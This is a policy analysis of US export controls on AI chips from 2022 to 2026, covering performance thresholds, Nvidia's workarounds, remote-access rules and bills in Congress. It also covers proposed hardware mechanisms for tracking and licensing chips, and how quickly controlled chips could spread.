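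Compute controls are likely to face the same kind of political pressure that supercomputer controls did. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee urged him to raise the export limit because the company's workstations had started to exceed it. Manufacturers kept pressing for higher limits even though China bought only about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004. Chip companies with more to gain from the Chinese market would have a stronger reason to lobby.

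Controls became stricter after the sales to Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories. Congress required companies to give the government ten days' notice before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and required officials to inspect such computers after delivery. Inspectors could usually confirm a computer's location but not how it was being used. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

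## How AI chip export thresholds have changed since 2022

The American export rules on AI chips began in October 2022 with a test that used two numbers, and officials have changed them every year since. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below the limits. The rules now also cover memory, the number of chips an exporter can sell and the renting of chips abroad. But since January 2026, Chinese buyers have had a realistic chance of a licence for chips more than three times as fast as the original limit.

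### Calculating TPP

The main measure in the rules is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply–accumulate operations per second) × (bit width).

A multiply–accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition. Manufacturers usually count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because the bit length is halved.

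| Chip | Main use | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Data centres | 4,990 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,300 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,700 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia H20 | Data centres in China | 2,370 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centres | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | Data centres | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | Data centres | 20,900 | 6,000 |
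| Nvidia B300 | Data centres | 56,000 | 8,000 |

### From slow links to small chips

The October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links carrying at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020, has a TPP of 4,990 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so officials seem to have set the limits to cover it.

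Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost identical to the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, yet Nvidia could sell it to China because its links were too slow to meet the second condition. Engineers can partly make up for slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and found ways to reduce delays from moving data between them.

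The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, closed this loophole a year later by dropping the link test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect in November 2023, required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however slow its links.

A limit on TPP alone would have left another loophole, because a company could divide the H100's design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of just under 4,000, and sell them together. The 2023 rule therefore also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, and each of the four smaller chips would have the same density. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 need a licence if their density is 5.92 or more, so the smaller chips would need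 one too. A second set of limits covers weaker data-centre chips, including those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

### Gaming cards above the limit

Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale five days after officials released the 2022 rule. Its TPP was about 10% above the rule's threshold of 4,800, but the rule didn't cover it because it lacked the fast links that the rule also required. Officials dropped the link test in 2023, which brought the card under the controls.

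The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is about 40% above the limit. Its 4-bit speed of roughly 1,680 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 6,700. Its 16-bit speed of 210 trillion gives only 3,360, but the rule uses the higher figure.

The density limits don't apply to chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, so these chips need a licence only if their TPP reaches 4,800. Even then, the 2023 rule let exporters send them to China after notifying the government, provided officials didn't object. Nvidia made slower versions of its gaming chips for China, the RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D, with TPPs of about 4,700 and 4,750.

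Only the best data-centre chips exceeded the total processing performance (TPP) limit of 4,800 in 2020, but Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, exceeded it two years later. The TPP of Nvidia's best gaming card then grew by about 11% a year between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. The RTX 5080, the next card below the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 3,600. If its successors improve at the same rate, they will pass 4,800 within three years.

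Officials could raise the limit, as they did when desktop computers reached the old supercomputer limits, or process notifications for an ordinary consumer product. They could also exempt gaming cards, but the exemption would depend on how the seller markets the card, regardless of how the buyer uses it. A few gaming cards pose little risk, while 500 RTX 5090s could do enough computation in a year to reach the draft treaty's limit on training.

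### Memory and the H20

Chinese companies that design their own AI chips still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly all of which comes from South Korean and American manufacturers. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this limit generally allows exports of HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and blocks its successors. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, read the change as an attempt to prevent loopholes. The restriction may not work for long, since Chinese manufacturers already make HBM2 and had announced plans to ship the more advanced HBM3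 by 2026.

The limit applies only to memory sold separately. Memory packaged with a processor falls under the limits for processors, which didn't include memory bandwidth. Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20, a chip it made mainly for export to China. The H20's TPP of 2,370 and density of 2.9 are just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, but its memory bandwidth is about 20% higher than the H100's.

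This makes the H20 a poor chip for training but a good one for running models. When one user runs a 16-gigabyte model, memory bandwidth would limit an H100 to about 209 tokens per second and an H20 to 250, even though the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. The H100 would still be much better at serving many users at once if it had enough memory for their conversations.

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China, then reversed it a few months later, according to the legal-affairs publication Lawfare. The chip stayed the same, so the policy changed for political reasons rather than to keep up with technology.

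### The Diffusion Rule

Controls on sales to China don't stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Close allies would have received broad exemptions, while most other countries would have had quotas. The standard quota was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models.

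Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Chip companies and allied governments had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied.

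A less prominent rule from the same month has lasted longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories that make and package chips for other companies to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. This makes it harder for a designer to get a restricted chip made by describing it as a weaker one. In November 2026 officials reduced the ways factories can overcome the presumption.

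### Why the government allowed the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government collecting 25% of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into the export rules in January. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence to sell such chips to China, but they now review applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just inside both limits, with a TPP of 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

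To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exporting it must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The bureau expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

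The bureau said briefly that the change was necessary for the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It didn't explain how selling chips to China would strengthen that leadership. Supporters of such sales often argue that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from domestic suppliers and help them catch up. Del Sozzo and colleagues have some sympathy with this argument but worry about what China could do with H200s.

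They measured the effect of the change by comparing the TPP of the B300, then the highest of any chip available in the United States, with that of the best chip Nvidia could export. Under the 2025 rules, the best exportable chip was the H20, and the B300's TPP was 23.6 times as high (56,000 ÷ 2,370). Once the government allowed H200 sales, the ratio fell to 3.54. It would have been the same under the original 2022 rule, which allowed exports of the H800, because the H800 had the same TPP as the H200.

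The gap has since grown again. Nvidia's Rubin, at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 140,000, almost nine times the H200's. A fixed limit can therefore leave a rival's best imported chip further and further behind the frontier, even as it becomes an inconvenient restriction on gaming cards.

Buyers can make up for slower chips with more of them, so the gap between single chips is a weaker guide to what a country can do than the gap per dollar, which fell from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. The same money could now buy twice as much TPP. The H200 is only slightly more powerful than Huawei's best chip, but Huawei's production capacity is tiny compared with Nvidia's, so large shipments would help China most by giving it more chips. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could apply to send 200,000 to China. Those 200,000 chips could together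 repeat GPT-4's training run in about four days.

The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) makes a similar case for tighter limits. It cites Lin Junyang, an AI lead at Alibaba, who said that America's compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours." It also argues that American companies shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese customers during a shortage. The January conditions address that concern, but they rely largely on exporters' own certifications.

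So far, the policy may have had less effect than either side expected. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s but still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and let Chinese developers train models on them.

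The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this exemption. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or face possible restrictions on future purchases. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

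The bureau also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if exporters report the shipments.

(The new rule writes "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones wrote "artificial intelligence", because of a presidential order. It means ordinary AI, not the superintelligence that the draft treaty would postpone.)

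"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H100s reach that total, and they could complete a third of GPT-4's training run in a year. The total includes compute at linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but the slow links between them would make it harder to train a large model.

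The supercomputer controls never limited total performance, and buyers got around them by connecting many permitted machines. But a limit on total TPP also becomes outdated as hardware gets cheaper. About 215 B300s reach 12 million TPP, and at $40,000 each they would cost $8.6 million. If price-performance grows by 15–35% a year, the same TPP will cost between $21,000 and $530,000 in 20 years. Unless officials raised the limit, data centres would then need licences to serve quite small customers.

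### Technology, evasion and politics

Since 2022, officials have kept the original limit of 4,800 and added other tests, exemptions and a separate limit for case-by-case review. They have not yet raised the original limit because ordinary hardware had caught up with it, whereas in the 1990s they repeatedly raised the supercomputer limit to follow the market.

Most of the tightening has followed attempts to get around the rules, some of them legal. Officials introduced the 2023 rule in response to the A800 and H800 chips, and the November 2026 rule in response to offshore rentals. They moved beyond limiting the speed of a single chip because designers can improve the memory instead, and even when the whole chip is limited, buyers can get more chips or rent them in another country. Each additional limit closes off a substitute but requires officials to know more about customers, contracts and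 data centres.

The loosening has been mainly political. The Diffusion Rule and the H20 ban both ended within months, before anyone could learn much about how well they worked. Politics also influenced the timing of the latest rule. Four days before the government filed it, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was out of his job over reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Nvidia has since reinstated him. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes how the scandal increased support in Congress for new limits.

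But Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" and Morrison Foerster notes that people had generally expected some of the changes, so the scandal doesn't explain the rule's content. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

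Frequent political reversals may be a bigger problem than outdated thresholds for a control that has to last decades. Officials can correct a threshold in a few months, but if they allow sales for a year, buyers keep the chips for much longer.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress may soon make reversals harder by writing some limits into law. Faisal reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

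The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, presents it as support for the president's own policy (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). But a House committee advanced the bill shortly after the January rule, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes it as an attempt to stop shipments of the H200 and MI325X. An article posted in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) reports that the ban would originally have lasted two years and that technology companies strongly opposed all three bills.

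The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track exported chips. Reuters lists a fourth bill on remote access, which the Overwatch Act now also addresses. A law would make it harder for a later administration to drop the November rule.

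None of the bills had passed by early December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimates up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures pass.

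The Overwatch Act would also make bandwidth part of the legal definition of a restricted chip. One of its limits is a combined bandwidth of 1,700 gigabytes per second, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. The RTX 5090's memory bandwidth alone exceeds that, but the bill exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres. A policy committee could change the limits by majority vote, but not until 18 months after the government had sent Congress a national security strategy on advanced chips. After the first rule, Nvidia replaced the A100 with the A800 in less than 18 months.

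## How long it takes to build controls into the world's chips

The Chip Security Act would make companies track exported AI chips, and Nvidia's newest chips can already help with that. Features that limit what a chip can do are further off. When they arrive, they will control only the chips that have them, and the world already has AI hardware equal to about 44 million H100s.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

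A location check starts when a trusted server sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, far longer than a chip in Singapore would need.

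The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also doesn't identify who is renting the chip.

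An owner can cheat by disconnecting the chip. The missing replies would alert officials, but the officials wouldn't know where to look. A more ambitious owner could extract the chip's secret key and put it in an ordinary computer near the server. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (rebuilding.tech) that this would be very hard to do for thousands of chips. He thinks only state-backed groups with physical access to the chips might manage it.

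Nvidia already offers a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. Software on each server sends Nvidia data about the chip's condition, and once a day the chip signs measurements of its own configuration so that Nvidia can check for tampering. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delay to judge whether a chip is where it should be. The tool was optional when Nvidia first presented it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that the tool would become compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, but gave no starting date.

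Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were Rubins, Nvidia's fastest, they would provide only about 2% of the world's AI computing power. The signed check works on Blackwell and Rubin chips but not on the H100, which can only run the monitoring software.

### Licences, link limits and records of use

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which each chip has a budget of operations and counts the ones it performs. When the budget runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down sharply until the owner gets a new licence. A budget of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 39 days at 30% of its peak speed. A training run of 10^24 operations would use up a thousand of these licences, and the issuer could refuse to renew them. Firmware, the chip's built-in software, could do the counting. Special circuits would be harder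 to tamper with but would take longer to develop.

A manufacturer could also sell chips in fixed sets that exchange data at full speed only with each other, which would make large clusters hard to assemble. Nvidia has already sold the A800 and H800, which have permanently slower links, but chips in a fixed set would also have to recognise each other. Training methods that need little communication, such as DiLoCo, would weaken this control.

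Records of chip use would help inspectors check what a developer has done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips produce trustworthy measurements, such as the size of a workload or the hours it ran. If each chip signs its running total, altering the total would invalidate the signature. An inspector could add up the totals and compare them with the developer's declared training runs. But a total of 10^24 operations could come from one illegal training run or from a year of answering customers' questions, so the record would also need to include information about the type of work.

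The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor and the AI chip together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor checks whether the chip is following agreed rules, and the chip could destroy itself if someone tries to open the enclosure. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes making the whole design open source so that rival governments could inspect it. It also proposes making the design strong enough to resist tampering by states.

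*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. The table combines its ratings with what Nvidia sells.

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed checks of a chip's identity and configuration | In products, but a version strong enough for governance needs research |
| Location by signal delay | In products as software; a version built into hardware needs research |
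| Permanently slower links | In products |
| Full-speed links only within a fixed set | A proposal |
| Licences that the hardware enforces | A proposal that needs research |
| On-chip counting of operations | A proposal that needs research |
| FlexHEG | A proposal that needs research |

Nvidia's signed checks are best thought of as a working prototype for the checks a treaty would need. They help customers confirm that nobody has tampered with their chips, but a treaty's checks would have to work even when the customer does the tampering.

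### Privacy, security and sales

Location checks raise fewer privacy problems than records of use. Burga points out that a timed signal reveals only a chip's rough location and none of the owner's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. Records of use can reveal the size and timing of training runs, which are commercial secrets. Researchers hope to let an inspector confirm a claim about a workload without seeing the details, but the methods still need research.

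Nvidia has objected most strongly on security grounds. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Critics have also compared the Chip Security Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for police to read messages. The Action Fund replies that a location check gives nobody a key to private data.

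That is a good answer for location checks, and Nvidia's own software can't change anything on a customer's server. The answer doesn't help much with licences, because a chip that stops working without a valid licence does have a kill switch. Anyone who disrupted the licensing system could shut down many data centres at once, and anyone who stole the key used to sign licences could forge licences that every chip that relies on that key would accept. Governments also have to worry about each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that whoever makes the secure processors or enclosures might build in a secret way to extract the keys. An open design reduces this risk, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory had followed it.

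Manufacturers also fear losing sales if customers prefer chips without controls. Burga would therefore reward manufacturers for adding controls. Under his proposal, a buyer in certain countries could import 200 H100s a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. He wanted to amend a licence exception in the Diffusion Rule, which the government has since withdrawn, but other export rules could use the same incentive. He cites a precedent from 2016, when American officials relaxed export rules for data with strong encryption. The major American cloud companies now advertise storage that meets that encryption standard.

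The industry's public position has changed quickly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes Nvidia's November announcement as part of a shift away from its earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia made the announcement shortly before its chief executive had to answer questions in Congress about smuggling.

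### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips. In early December 2026, the Act was due to be included in the annual defence bill but was not yet law.

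*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the deadlines in the committee's version of the act, which may differ from the final text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require some way of checking that exported chips had not gone to forbidden destinations. The options include signal delay and periodic visits to the buyer's site, so companies might be able to comply without changing their chips. The department would also have up to two years to assess stronger features. It could then take up to two more years to require them, or decide not to.

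If Congress passes that version in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic checks and one year for the assessment, and it required the department to mandate any stronger features it found appropriate. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. She also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips out beforehand.

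The Act applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Since about 72% of AI computing power is sold in the United States, most chips could fall outside the requirement. Manufacturers may find it simpler to put the same features in every chip, but American owners would be free to leave them turned off. This gap might be acceptable for an export control, but a treaty on training would have to cover chips in every country that signed it.

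Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A chip could connect to others only after its licence passed a check.

### From research to production

Published estimates of the time each stage takes are sparse, and some cover more than one stage.

| Stage | Estimate or nearest guide |
|---|---|
| Research | Little needed for location by signal delay; possibly years for licences and other features (Burga) |
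| Security testing | Up to two years for the assessment in the Chip Security Act |
| Chip design | About two years between recent Nvidia generations |
| Legal mandate | Up to one year for basic checks and four for stronger features, after Congress passes the Act |
| Production and replacement | More than a year before new chips make up most of the world's computing power (*Mechanisms to Verify*) |

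The two-year assessment is only a rough guide to how long testing would take, since officials would spend part of it choosing what to test. Burga suggests paying outsiders to attack the features and introducing the features gradually, but doesn't estimate how long that would take. Under his draft rule, applications would open after 60 days for location checks and after 10 months for features that limit performance. Ten months looks early, since he expects some of these features to need years of work.

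The design stage can add a further delay, because a feature that isn't ready when engineers finish designing one generation of chips has to wait for the next. FlexHEG might avoid some of this delay because its secure processor goes beside the AI chip instead of inside it. Firmware is faster still, and can reach chips already sold if their owners install the update.

The stages can overlap. Suppose research and testing take three years, the next chip generation takes two, and lawmakers finish their work in the meantime. The first chips with built-in controls would then go on sale around the end of 2031. That would be much too late if an AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, but early enough for a control that has to work in 2045, provided the new chips are in wide use by then.

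### How fast new chips take over

How fast they spread depends mainly on how fast the installed base, meaning all working AI chips, grows. Measure the installed base by its total computing power, and suppose it grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it is *g*^*t* times its original size. If every new chip has the feature and no old chip leaves service, the old chips make up 1/*g*^*t* of the total, so

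share with the feature = 1 − *g*^(−*t*).

If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, roughly the current rate, the share of the world's computing power with built-in controls reaches 84% after two years. At 1.2-fold annual growth, it takes five years to reach 60%.

Retirements speed this up. If owners retire a fraction *r* of the old chips each year and the total still grows at the same rate, then

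share with the feature = 1 − ((1 − *r*)/*g*)^*t*.

The next table uses a retirement rate of 11% a year, the earlier estimate for chips whose price-performance grows by 30% a year.

| Growth of the installed base | Retired each year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | None | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2.5-fold | 11% | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1.2-fold | None | 31% | 60% | 84% |
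| 1.2-fold | 11% | 45% | 78% | 95% |
| No growth | 11% | 21% | 44% | 69% |

Retiring old chips hardly affects the share of chips with built-in controls while the industry is growing fast, but it accounts for most of the rise in that share when growth is slow. Growth will probably be slow on long timelines, especially under an agreement that limits chip production. If production stopped altogether, the share would stay at zero because no new chips would enter use.

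These figures assume that every new chip in the world has the feature. If makers outside the agreement supply 10% of new computing power, the share of all computing power with the feature is 76% after two years of 2.5-fold annual growth and can never exceed 90%. If only US exports have the feature, and they make up 28% of new computing power, the share after two years is about 24%.

### The old chips still work

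Many chips can lack a safeguard even when most of the world's computing power has it. Suppose every new chip had a perfect safeguard from today, the installed base grew 20% a year, and 3% of old chips broke down each year. After 20 years, chips without the safeguard would make up only 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, but they would still equal about 24 million H100s. That is enough for 1.5 million clusters of the size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored facilities.

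The 11% retirement rate is useful for estimating which chips large data centres will be running, but the much lower physical failure rate is better for estimating which chips a smuggler or private group could have.

Delay leaves more chips without controls. If the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year and the first controlled chips go on sale four years from now, the stock without controls will have grown 39-fold by then, to the equivalent of 1.7 billion H100s. Two years later, controlled chips will make up 84% of the installed base, the same share they would reach in two years if sales began today. A government that judged its progress by this share alone would therefore miss the growth in the number of chips without controls.

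A small share of chips left without controls can be enough to defeat a control on a fixed capability, so officials would also have to track the old chips. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a register of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because its records could later help verify a treaty.

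### Decades to spread and decades to break

Lack of time is the main practical obstacle to these features, and long timelines would remove it. Engineers could try several designs and fix early failures in later generations of chips. Governments could test the features by using them to enforce export controls before relying on them in a treaty, and owners would have time to replace most of their chips.

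Attackers would also have decades to look for flaws in the controls. A software update can often fix a mistake in firmware, but not a flaw in the circuits that protect a chip's secret key. If the chance of someone finding such a flaw in a given generation of chips were 5% each year, the chance of at least one being found in 20 years would be 64%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has the data for a real estimate. The manufacturer could fix the next generation, but the wait for older chips to be replaced would start again, and the broken chips would join the uncontrolled stock.

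Old chips would also be cheap to practise on. A laboratory could buy a hundred from a bankrupt cloud company and destroy them while looking for a weakness. The manufacturer might no longer be issuing updates for chips that old.

Burga's draft rule would require features that are expensive to remove, with a cost that rises with the number of chips. Such safeguards would be much harder to remove from a large cluster than from a small one. If removal took a team one week per chip, sixteen chips would take under four months and 10,000 would take 192 years. A hardware safeguard could therefore keep working against an unlicensed frontier run long after a small group could defeat it on a few chips. A flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely through software would be far more serious, because it could be used on 10,000 chips almost as easily as on one.

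A longer timeline also gives manufacturers outside the agreement more time to catch up. Burga warns that broad export restrictions encourage foreign customers to find other suppliers, and unpopular chip features could do the same. China's output of AI chips is small today, but a Chinese company that could match Nvidia in 2040 might sell chips without controls to anyone. Even an unbreakable safeguard would then cover a shrinking share of the market, unless China had joined the agreement and trusted the design enough to use it in its own chips.
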